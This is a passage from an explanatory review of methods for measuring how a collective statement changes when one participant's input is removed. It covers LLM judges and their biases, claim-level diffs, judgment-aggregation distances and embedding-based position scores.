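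Language models at first seemed bad at rating conditional similarity. In 2023, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, and two years later Song and colleagues got 0.44 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1. But part of the problem was the human ratings. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) checked 300 of them in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* and found 69 inaccurate. They also tested models on items that people had rated again for *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024), and got 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the prompts also differed. All these figures come from captions of about a dozen words on subjects such as surfers and hot dogs, so they don't show how well a model would rate a change in the conditions or reasons in a political statement.

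Specifying which aspect to compare doesn't always settle what counts as similar. Zhang and colleagues point out that two raters comparing the number of people in two scenes may disagree about "two" and "three", with one rating them similar because the numbers are close and the other rating them different because they aren't equal. A judge comparing a 20 mph limit with a 25 mph limit has the same problem. The researchers added a rule to their instructions that only equal numbers count as highly similar.

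*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) compares two texts conditional on a third text rather than on a named aspect. To isolate what one source contributed to a text, the method first deletes the words that source shares with another source from both the source and the text. If two members of the speed-limit group both demand funded enforcement, their shared words count for neither of them, much as a leave-one-out comparison gives both a zero. The method needs no language model, but it matches words rather than meanings, so it would treat "funded" and "paid for" as unrelated.

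### Comparing judges with people

The most direct evidence on LLM judges of group texts comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). To build its dataset, DeliberationBank, the researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and compulsory vaccination. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions, and 4,500 other people evaluated the summaries, six for each one.

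Each of these annotators first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated a summary from 1 to 5 and, in a second task, compared it with another summary on the same question. Both tasks covered four criteria: how well the summary reflected the annotator's own perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether the annotator would approve of policymakers using it.

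General-purpose language models received the same guidelines and material as the annotators, including the annotator's opinion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the models' judgements and the annotators' never exceeded 0.4. In the rating task it was highest for representativeness and policy approval, at around 0.30 to 0.35. Correlations were mostly lower in the comparison task, although informativeness reached about 0.37. With five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.12 on informativeness.

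These figures may be low partly because the human ratings are inconsistent. Each item had only one annotator, so the study can't show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed, or whether one person would have given the same rating a week later. If people's ratings vary a lot in these ways, even an excellent judge's ratings will correlate only modestly with them.

The annotators had not written any of the opinions in the summaries they judged. They could decide whether a summary reflected their view, but unlike participants in a leave-one-out comparison, they could not look for their own contribution. Of the two tasks, the comparison task is closer to judging S against S₋ᵢ, because the annotator sees two texts on the same question side by side. However, the two summaries could come from different models and different numbers of opinions. S and S₋ᵢ will usually be more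 alike, so a judge that struggles with the comparison task will probably struggle with them too.

### Training a judge on people's ratings

The DeliberationBank researchers also trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the annotations. It reads a question, one person's opinion and one summary, and predicts that person's four ratings. On the annotations held back for testing, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings. The next best model in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.20. These averages cover all four ratings, while the 0.30 to 0.35 above covers only the two on which language models did best. DeliberationJudge took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the language models took more than eight.

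To measure the effect of a removal, one could give the model participant i's opinion with S, then with S₋ᵢ, and subtract the two scores. The published test didn't include such subtractions, which are harder to get right than a single score. Suppose the correct scores are 0.60 and 0.55. If the model gives 0.55 and 0.60, each score is off by only 0.05, but the difference has the wrong sign.

Training also helped much less on unfamiliar topics. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, DeliberationJudge's correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. The much larger GPT-4.1, trained on the same data to test whether it would transfer better, reached only 0.16 and about zero, respectively, on the new questions. A trained judge therefore seems to need ratings from each topic, just as the projection that Blair and colleagues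 learned from votes has to be fitted to each topic.

Song and colleagues found a similar benefit from training for image captions. An 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings when it was only given examples in its prompt, 0.40 after ordinary training on the ratings, and 0.48, higher than GPT-4o's, after training that rewarded it for putting the items in the right order. *DIAL* (2026) combines several LLM judges with a limited number of human comparisons to reduce the amount of human data needed.

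All the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well predict people's ratings better, but there seems to be no published test of 2026 models on DeliberationBank or anything similar. Researchers have instead tested whether irrelevant features of a text or prompt sway these models' verdicts.

### Order, length and tone

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such a test on five recent models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer came first, and asked again. Because a judge may give a different verdict even when the prompt stays the same, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on simple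 repetition. If swapping the answers changes 9 percent of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4 percent, the bias is 5 percentage points.

The 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The study also covers eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers were swapped. The typed models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, which could make them attractive for comparing thousands of statements.

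The order in which two texts appear still affects the verdicts of some slightly older models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), models compared summaries, which are closer to collective statements than answers to questions are. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 conflicting cases and almost no overall lean towards either position. GPT-4o-mini, like Haiku, favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, so a fixed correction for each model would be unsafe.

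A safer remedy is to ask in both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) includes a formula for separating the judge's preference from the effect of position. Suppose that the judge says which of two versions is nearer to S on a scale from +2 (the first is much nearer) to −2 (the second is much nearer). Let q be its preference for version D over version C, and b its lean towards whatever comes first. The answer with D first is v₁ = q + b, and the answer with C first is v₂ = −q + b, so

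q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

If the judge answers +2 with D first and 0 with C first, then q and b are both 1, so half of the apparent preference for D in the first answer came from its position.

Asking a judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, also helps identify less reliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers for which the correct choice was known. Judges were right 60 to 69 percent of the time when they gave the same verdict in both orders. When the verdict changed with the order, the judge's first answer was right 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance.

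Swapping the order of the two texts doesn't correct for a bias about length, because the longer text is still longer in second place. Earlier judges tended to favour long answers. The five 2026 models in the test by Lukassen and colleagues seem to do the opposite. Padding the better answer with empty words turned some of their verdicts against it, even though the instructions told them to ignore length. This could be a problem for a leave-one-out comparison when removing one person's input deletes a sentence, as in going from D to S. A judge that favours shorter texts might choose S because it is shorter and overlook the missing worry.

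Emotional tone still swayed the 2026 language models, and it swayed the typed decision models much more. A typical typed decision model picked the better answer 99 percent of the time, but only 42 percent of the time after the researchers rewrote that answer in an emotional tone. One angry participant could affect the tone of a whole statement, and a judge might then mistake that for a change in position.

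In all of these tests, the model judged which text was better. A model that rates how different two texts are may be less sensitive to their order or length, or sensitive in other ways, but there is little evidence about this so far.

### What averaging can and can't fix

A judge can give different answers to the same question even when S and S₋ᵢ stay fixed, which adds to the baseline variation in the statements themselves. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduces this inconsistency but doesn't always remove it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent.

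For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 5 percent overall, but about 40 percent for the comparisons on which its answer varied. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly reports instability for two Qwen3 models of about 0.13 to 0.16 on easy pairs and about 0.4 on hard ones. S and S₋ᵢ often differ by a clause, so it will often be hard to judge which is better. Ratings of similarity may be steadier. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 100 caption pairs five times, the five sets of ratings agreed closely (0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

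Repeating the judgement and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's changes of verdict largely cancelled out over a whole benchmark, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge. For a group of five participants, one comparison per participant, judged five times in each order, takes 50 calls per judge.

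Averaging repeated runs does not remove errors that a judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that language models repeated their scores very consistently, but that the scores were biased in a direction that depended on the model. Suppose a judge overstates every difference by one point and also has a random error of about one point. Averaging 25 runs cuts the random error to about 0.2 points, but the average is still about one point too high.

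If the model's error is the same for everyone, it doesn't affect the ranking of participants within a group, only claims about amounts, such as that someone changed the statement "a lot". An error that depends on the kind of change is worse because it can distort the ranking. If a model consistently underrates the change when a condition drops out of the statement, it will rank the people who insisted on conditions too low, and repeating the question won't correct this.

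### When the same model writes and judges

A team that uses a language model to write collective statements may well use the same model to judge them. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote which answer removed only about 8 percent of this self-preference, and earlier work suggests that detailed rubrics don't eliminate it either. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models favored model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

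Self-preference matters less in a leave-one-out comparison because the same system writes S and S₋ᵢ, so a judge that favours its own style should favour both about equally. The bias would matter more if the judge compared an AI-written statement with one that a participant had written or edited.

A shared blind spot could do more damage, and the self-preference tests don't measure it. A model that drops the funding condition because it treats funding as a detail may also judge that the omission made little difference. A judge from another developer might catch the omission, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so two models that agree may just share the same habits. Comparing the model's judgments with ratings from a few of the participants would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

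## How can a change be counted claim by claim?

A claim-level diff has a separate rating for each claim, or single assertion, in the two statements instead of one overall rating. The result is a list with entries such as "dropped: the condition that enforcement is funded". A team can publish the list or calculate a score from it.

### From two statements to a list of changes

The method comes from fact-checking. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to know how much of a biography written by a language model was accurate. One verdict on the whole text would have told them little, because even a single sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. They therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked every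 fact against Wikipedia. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58 percent.

The same formula can compare two statements if one of them replaces Wikipedia as the source, but it checks only one direction, and a diff has to check both. It measures the share of a text's claims that the source supports, and omissions don't lower the score. If D is the source and S the text, S gets a perfect score because everything in S is also in D, even though S leaves out the worry about longer journeys.

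The first step is to split the statements. S could become three claims:

1. The group supports a 20 mph limit near schools.
2. This support depends on funding for enforcement.
3. The group opposes lower limits elsewhere.

Each claim has to keep its meaning when read outside the statement. If the third claim lost the word "elsewhere", the group would seem to oppose the limit it supports in the first. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extraction method that puts any context it adds in brackets so that readers can tell it from the original wording.

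The second step matches the claims by entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two claims are the same if each entails the other. The third step labels each claim according to the result of the matching.

| Relation between the claims | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | Kept | "funded" becomes "paid for" |
| Only the old claim entails the new one | Weakened | a limit near all schools becomes a limit near primary schools |
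| The two can't both be true | Reversed | "supports" becomes "opposes" |
| The old claim has no counterpart | Dropped | the funding condition disappears |
| The new claim has no counterpart | Added | the worry about journeys appears |

The table leaves out the case in which the new claim entails the old one but not the reverse. This happens in C if the split keeps the funding condition in the same claim as the support it qualifies. Supporting the limit outright entails supporting it if enforcement is funded, so C makes a logically stronger commitment than S. A sixth label, "strengthened", covers this case. A check in only one direction could label the claim as kept, and the person who had insisted on the funding would then not see the change.

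Matching every claim with every other is feasible for short statements. Two statements of ten claims each have 100 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. For larger collections, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a shortcut. To compare research proposals with published papers, it uses embeddings to find the nearest claims and only then asks a language model how well they match. (The tendency of embeddings to place a reversal near its original is useful for once, because a reversed claim ought to be among the candidates.)

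The matching instructions also determine what counts as a change. Those in *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that traces an AI-written answer back to research papers, allow minor differences in specificity as long as the core assertion is the same. The instructions in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) are looser and treat two texts as equivalent if one contains a subset of the other's information. That may be reasonable for their purpose of combining several responses into one, but in a leave-one-out comparison it would make both C and D equivalent to S.

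*Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by the sets of questions that each can answer, rather than by their claims. S answers the question of what the group's support depends on and C doesn't, so the difference between their sets shows what C lost. But B answers almost exactly the same questions as S and gives the opposite answer to one of them, so comparing the questions without the answers would barely detect the reversal.

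### What the score depends on

Let K be the set of claims in S and K′ the set in the other version. The Jaccard distance is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which here is the share of all distinct claims that appear in both sets:

D(S, S₋ᵢ) = 1 − |K ∩ K′| / |K ∪ K′|

The distance is 0 if the two statements make the same claims and 1 if they share none, and it doesn't depend on which statement comes first. The table gives the distance from S under two ways of splitting statements into claims. The first treats the funding condition as a separate claim, as in the list above. The second keeps the condition inside the claim it limits, so S has only two claims: the group supports a 20 mph limit near schools if enforcement is funded, and it opposes lower limits elsewhere.

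| Version | Condition as its own claim | Condition inside its claim |
|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | 0 | 0 |
| B (reversed stance) | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| C (condition gone) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D (concern added) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under the first split, C keeps two of the three claims in S and adds nothing, so its distance from S is 1/3. D keeps all three and adds a fourth. B opposes the limit even with funding, so it sets no condition and has two claims. B and S contain four distinct claims between them and share one.

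Under the second split, C no longer contains S's claim about schools, but a different claim without the condition. The calculation treats this as one claim lost and another gained, as it does a reversal, so C and B are both 2/3 from S. A council that still wants the limit gets the same score as one that has turned against it, because the distance depends only on whether claims match, not on how they differ.

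Metropolitansky and Larson require that each extracted claim be true whenever the source text is true, and the first split fails that test. A group that supports a limit *if* enforcement is funded hasn't said that it supports the limit. The three claims are equivalent to S only when taken together. That is enough to pass the completeness check in *DecMetrics* (2025), which tests whether the merged claims support the original text. The second split passes both tests but produces the odd tie.

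The first split suits the parent who wants the limit no matter what, and the second suits the person who insisted on funding. Whoever writes the splitting instructions therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whose idea of the policy the score reflects.

Weights make such decisions explicit. If w(c) is the importance of claim c, the weighted distance is

D(S, S₋ᵢ) = 1 − (total weight of the shared claims) / (total weight of all distinct claims)

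With the first split, if the funding condition has a weight of 3 and every other claim has a weight of 1, C is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 from S and D is 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 from S. If the worry about journeys has the weight of 3 instead, the distances are 0.33 for C and 0.5 for D, which reverses the order.

Weighting all claims equally is also a choice. Min and colleagues state that their score assumes all claims are equally important, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, repeats the assumption. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes each fact's importance into account when measuring how many of the relevant facts an answer covers. A fact-checker may be able to defend one set of weights for everybody, but in a group that disagrees about what matters, it might be fairer to let each participant set the weights for their own score. Scores would then no longer be comparable between participants.

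Partial credit for near matches can separate C from B without changing the split. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* uses a language model to rate how far one claim covers another on a scale from 1 to 5, then converts the rating ℓ to a match of (ℓ − 1)/4. A 3 means partial coverage with important details differing, and a 4 means that only minor details are missing. If C's claim about schools gets a 3, it counts as half a match. The shared total is then 1.5 and the combined total is 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which puts C at a distance of 0.4. With a 4, the distance would be 0.22, so treating funding as a minor detail would nearly halve the score. The same problem arose with overall ratings. The scale also needs a rule for contradictions, because a reversed claim could get a 2, which means that the claims share only a topic, and would then count as a quarter of a match.

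The Jaccard distance still depends on the length of the statement. Losing one claim out of three gives a distance of 1/3, and losing one out of ten gives 1/10. It shrinks more slowly with length than cosine distance does, and reporting the number of changed claims alongside it avoids this dependence on length.

### How reliable the splitting is

Most claims that current methods extract are faithful to the text. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, all with the same version of GPT-4o. The share of claims that followed from the source ranged from 89.1 to 99.2 percent, with Claimify at 99.0. Their method of checking whether the source entailed a claim seems fairly dependable. A prompted GPT-4o disagreed with the researchers' labels on five of 80 claims, while a smaller model trained to recognize entailment disagreed on 32 or 12, depending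 on the set-up.

Extracted claims can be faithful to the text and still omit much of it. VeriScore, which scored 99.2 percent on faithfulness, captured only 56.1 percent of the separate pieces of verifiable information in the sentences, against 87.6 percent for Claimify. Omissions are a particular problem for a diff, because if the extractor finds the funding condition in S but misses it in S₋ᵢ, the condition is listed as dropped when it is still there. Larger models help. *Peerify* (2026) reports a test on peer reviews of scientific papers, which mix facts with opinions much as collective statements do. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.915. The difference was mostly because GPT-5-mini missed fewer claims.

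Several recent checks put the share of faulty output at around a tenth. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound of 8 to 12 percent of claims, based on manually checking 50 examples. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages and no omissions or inventions. Correcting those 11 passages changed their scores by 0.07 on average, but changed the average over all 120 by only 0.006. Errors at this rate should therefore have little effect on an average over many texts. They can matter more in a single leave-one-out comparison, where one bad claim in a statement of three is a third of the claims.

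Extraction methods differ far more in how many claims they produce than in how accurate those claims are. VeriScore extracted 7,420 claims from a set of Copilot answers, and DnD extracted 27,717 from the same answers. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several methods to the same machine-written biographies and got between 20.0 and 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported. The FActScore of these unchanged biographies also varied with the method. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter most. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples each produced about 32 claims per biography, while the method that produced 42.3 used new examples that split sentences into single properties and relations.

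There may be no correct number of claims in a sentence. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those 66. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. In *MedScore* (2025), the original FActScore method split medical advice so finely that annotators judged 81.3 percent of the resulting claims wrong, although they looked at only three answers.

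Using one method for both statements removes only some of this variation. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model extracted claims three times from the same piece of reasoning. The average overlap between runs was 0.89 for text from one model and 0.79 for text from another, so the average Jaccard distance between extractions from the same text was 0.11 or 0.21. The larger distance is not far below the 1/4 that separates D from S. The test counted claims as the same only if they matched exactly, so matching by entailment should reduce these distances. Extracting the claims of S once and then looking for each in S₋ᵢ may also help, because both statements would start from the same split.

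Nearly all of these tests concern facts, but a collective statement consists largely of opinions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because their contents aren't debatable. Claimify deletes anything that can't be verified and skips sentences whose ambiguity it can't resolve. Applied unchanged, it might keep "we oppose lower limits elsewhere", which reports what a group thinks, and delete "other limits should not be lowered", which is a recommendation. The diff between S and its paraphrase would then show a dropped claim. Rewriting every claim as something the group holds ("the group wants other limits to stay as they are") should prevent this. Ambiguity is harder to handle, because vague wording may well be part of what makes a statement acceptable to people who disagree.

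*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) comes closer to political opinion, using Twitter posts about American elections and the football World Cup. Two people judged whether posts expressed particular claims. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for football and 0.66 for the elections. People reading political text thus disagree fairly often about whether it contains a claim, which limits how accurate we can say any automatic method is.

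Smaller claims don't reliably make the later comparison more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's fact-checking accuracy, at two to four times the cost, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies with inconsistent results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on a dataset where each small claim came with its own evidence, and lowered it by about the same amount on a dataset where the small claims didn't. For a diff, this suggests focusing on finding the right counterpart for each claim before splitting any finer.

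Splitting a collective statement into separate claims should help when the statement reverses one position and keeps four, because judging each position separately stops the four from hiding the reversal. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a checker that judges a compound claim as a whole can let two well-supported parts outweigh a third that the evidence contradicts.

### Claims that stand or fall together

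An extractor that produces both "the group supports a limit near schools" and "the group supports a 20 mph limit near schools" counts part of the same position twice. If removing one person's input reverses that position, both claims disappear. Such overlap is common. Wanner and colleagues noticed that some methods build up a sentence by adding one detail at a time. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), people rated the output of four methods, and the original FActScore method scored near zero for uniqueness.

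Economists and philosophers encountered double counting before language models were used to split texts into claims. The theory of judgment aggregation studies how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments. A judgment set is the list of propositions that someone accepts, and the usual distance between two such sets, the Hamming distance, is the number of propositions on which they disagree. In *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets*, Slavkovik and Ågotnes complain that researchers tend to import such measures from other fields without asking whether they suit logically related information.

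In *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, Duddy and Piggins (2012) use an example with three propositions, p, q and "both p and q". For instance, p could be "the town should set a 20 mph limit near schools" and q could be "the town should pay for enforcement there". Someone who accepts both and then gives up on enforcement has changed their mind about one thing, but the Hamming distance is 2 because rejecting q also forces them to reject "both p and q".

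An alternative is to count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of answers into the other. This method lists every consistent combination of answers and counts a combination C as "between" A and B if C includes every answer that A and B share. Two combinations are one step apart if no other combination lies between them. The distance between any other two is the number of steps in the shortest route.

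| From | To | Hamming distance | Coherent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and enforcement | Limit only | 2 | 1 |
| Limit and enforcement | Neither | 3 | 2 |
| Limit only | Enforcement only | 2 | 2 |

The controversial rule is that neighbours are always one step apart. Duddy and Piggins argue that if nothing lies between A and B, anyone who accepts the points A and B share must either accept everything else in A or reject all of it, so the remaining differences amount to one disagreement. They prove that only their measure satisfies this rule along with four more conventional ones. Three of those define a mathematical distance, and the fourth requires some intermediate set to lie on a shortest route whenever a compromise exists.

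The measure used can affect which position looks like the best compromise. Suppose two people want both the limit and the enforcement, two want only the limit, and three want only the enforcement. Enforcement only has the smallest total Hamming distance, at 8 against 10 for having both. If we count coherent changes instead, having both has the smallest total, at 5 against 6 for enforcement only.

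This must be adapted for collective statements, because a judgment set includes a yes or no for every proposition and a statement leaves most of them unaddressed. One solution is to ask whether the statement *commits* the group to each claim, counting silence as no. With the condition kept inside its claim, three possible commitments on schools are supporting the limit if enforcement is funded, supporting it regardless, and opposing it regardless. S makes the first. C makes the first and second, so it is one step from S. B makes only the third, so it is two steps from S, because the group has to give up its support before it can commit to opposition. A reversal therefore no longer ties with a lost condition but counts as a larger change.

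But D is also one step from S, so the measure can't show whether a lost condition matters more than an added worry. It also depends on a person or model having identified the logical links correctly.

### The same change in a different vocabulary

Removing overlaps leaves a deeper problem, which philosophers of science know from the debate on truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In the 1970s David Miller objected to measuring this closeness by counting each theory's errors, because the count depends on the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out his argument with an example about the weather.

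Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. We can call weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The words "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" can describe every kind of weather as completely as the original words, and all three are true of the actual weather.

| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
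|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other. The new words can't be dismissed as artificial combinations of the old ones, because the old words can be defined from the new ones in the same way. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "both hot and minnesotan, or neither".

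One serious reply is that some properties are more real than others, and that "rainy" picks out a genuine feature of the world while "minnesotan" doesn't. We would then still have to find out which properties are genuine. The other reply is that sentences in the two vocabularies aren't equivalent, because a set of possibilities has a structure that includes which possibilities are neighbours, and the two vocabularies make different possibilities neighbours. This avoids the contradiction, but people who use different vocabularies then seem to lose any common standard for judging who is nearer the truth.

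In the speed-limit example, the second vocabulary is a natural one, because some people think of limits and enforcement as a package and believe a town should have both or neither. Suppose a statement calls for both. After one removal, it might call for enforcement only, or for neither. If we count by "limit" and "enforcement", the first alternative differs from the original on one point and the second on two. If we count by "limit" and "package", the first differs on two points, since it also breaks up the package, and the second on one. Listing all three claims and using the measure of Duddy and Piggins doesn't settle which change is larger, because every consistent position is then one step from every other.

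Unlike the philosophers, a group is describing its own disagreement, so it does not need a vocabulary that fits the structure of the universe. It can reasonably start with the terms of the question it was asked, or with those its members used in their opinions. A version of the first reply therefore works better here than in the original debate. It still fails when members think in different terms, and one of them might fairly object that the list divides the subject in the wrong places.

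### What a participant can check

The best argument for counting claim by claim is that participants can spot mistakes in the result and dispute them. A participant who receives a cosine distance of 0.03 has no way to dispute it, but one who reads "dropped: support depends on funding for enforcement" can check this against the two statements. They can say that the extractor misread a sentence, that the condition is still there in other words, or that the label should be "reversed". *PaperTrail* similarly shows readers which claims in an AI-written answer match a source and which do not. Whether participants want such lists is a separate question.

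The list of claims can also record who holds each view, if the instructions ask for it. "Some members worry about longer journeys" and "the group worries about longer journeys" are different claims. A diff that keeps the subject of each sentence will show this difference, even though it barely changes an embedding.

Reducing a statement to a list of claims removes most of its emphasis, order and tone. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* explicitly tells the model to disregard all three, along with connotation. A statement that opens with the worry about journeys and one that mentions it in the last line can produce identical sets of claims. So can "we strongly support" and "we are prepared to accept", if the extractor reduces both to support. The diff would then be empty for a participant who argued that the group should sound reluctant, even though the system had done what they asked. An extractor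 can be told to keep the strength of each commitment, and a program can easily record the order of the claims, but each added feature needs its own weight. It is simpler to print the two statements beside the list so that readers can see what it leaves out.

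## How is a shift in the statement's stance measured?

To tell whether someone pushed the group for or against a policy, it is enough to compare where each version of the statement stands on one question. Each version gets a position score, which places it on an axis from disagreement to agreement on that question, and the shift is the difference between the two scores. If S scores 1 on an axis from −3 to 3 and the version written without one participant scores 2, that participant lowered the group's support by one point.

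Cosine distance and Jaccard distance are never negative, so they measure how far a statement moved but not in which direction. The difference between two position scores has a sign that shows the direction, but it leaves out every change unrelated to the chosen question.

### An axis between two opposite sentences

Tessler and colleagues used position scores in their 2024 study to check whether the Habermas Machine favoured the majority. They built the axis from sentence embeddings, using the difference between an answer that affirms the question and one that denies it, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory". Let u⁺ and u⁻ be the embeddings of the two answers, and let every embedding have length 1. A simple score of this kind for a text x is

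position(x) = 2 · [cos(x, u⁺) − cos(x, u⁻)] / ‖u⁺ − u⁻‖²

The affirming sentence scores 1 and the denying sentence scores −1. Any other text scores higher the more its similarity to the affirming sentence exceeds its similarity to the denying one. Because both sentences are about voting, words like "ballot" and "turnout" raise both similarities by about the same amount and have little effect on the score.

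That cancellation is the advantage over plain cosine distance. In the earlier example with invented three-number embeddings, a text that reversed the original's stance in the same words was closer to the original than a text that agreed with it in new words. If the original and its reversal are the two ends of the axis, the agreeing text scores exactly 1, the same as the original.

In real embeddings, the step from "should not" to "should" includes the effect of the word "not" itself, so a supportive opinion full of negatives could score too low. The two ends may also lie close together, since adding a negation barely changes the embedding in some models. If the ends have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a stray difference of 0.01 between a text's two similarities changes its score by 0.1. If they have a similarity of 0.98, the same difference changes the score by 0.5, a quarter of the gap between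 the two ends' scores.

Tessler and colleagues compared the position scores of people's written opinions with the same people's ratings of their own agreement, and found a correlation of 0.64. The scores account for about 41 percent of the variation in the ratings (0.64 squared), which makes them useful for averages over thousands of opinions but imprecise for one person. Predicting each person's rating from their score would still produce errors about 77 percent as large as guessing the average rating every time. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the opinions rather than the embeddings, because a short text may not show how strongly its writer feels.

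### How much weight the minority had

Ninety-six percent of the group statements had a position within the range of their members' opinions. A weighted average always lies in that range, so the result is consistent with the machine combining opinions roughly as an average would. But the test is weak when at least one member leans each way, because a statement that took no side would also pass.

The minority's estimated weight is more informative. It was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. For example, suppose the majority's average position is 1 and the minority's is −1.5. With a minority weight of 0.29, the statement is at 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 1.5 = 0.275. With a weight of 0.36, it is at 0.10, which is 0.175 closer to the minority.

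The figure of 0.36 means that each member of the minority has about 1.24 times an equal share of the weight, and each member of the majority about 0.90 times. One possible reason for the minority's extra weight is that people who dislike a statement have more to say in their critiques. Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the purpose. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a designer could deliberately amplify minority voices by changing the rule for counting the simulated ballots.

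These weights are estimates across groups and don't measure a particular person's influence. An average of 0.29 could arise if the machine gave every minority its exact share, or if it gave half of the minorities no weight and the rest twice their share. The estimates also describe where statements ended up, not where they would have ended up without a particular person. For example, a system might make every statement more cautious than the opinions behind it. If the majority were at 1, the statements would be closer to 0, and therefore closer to the minority, even if the system never used the minority's opinions. The estimated minority weight would look substantial, but a leave-one-out comparison would show no shift when a dissenter was removed.

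### What an average predicts for one person

The weighted average also predicts how far the statement should move when one person is removed. Write oⱼ for the position of participant j's opinion, wⱼ for its weight, s for the position of S and s₋ᵢ for the position of S₋ᵢ. The weights add up to 1, so

s = Σ wⱼ · oⱼ

Suppose that removing participant i leaves the others' weights in the same proportions. They then have to share a total of 1 instead of 1 − wᵢ, which gives

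s₋ᵢ = (s − wᵢ · oᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

Multiplying by 1 − wᵢ and rearranging gives the shift:

s − s₋ᵢ = wᵢ · (oᵢ − s₋ᵢ)

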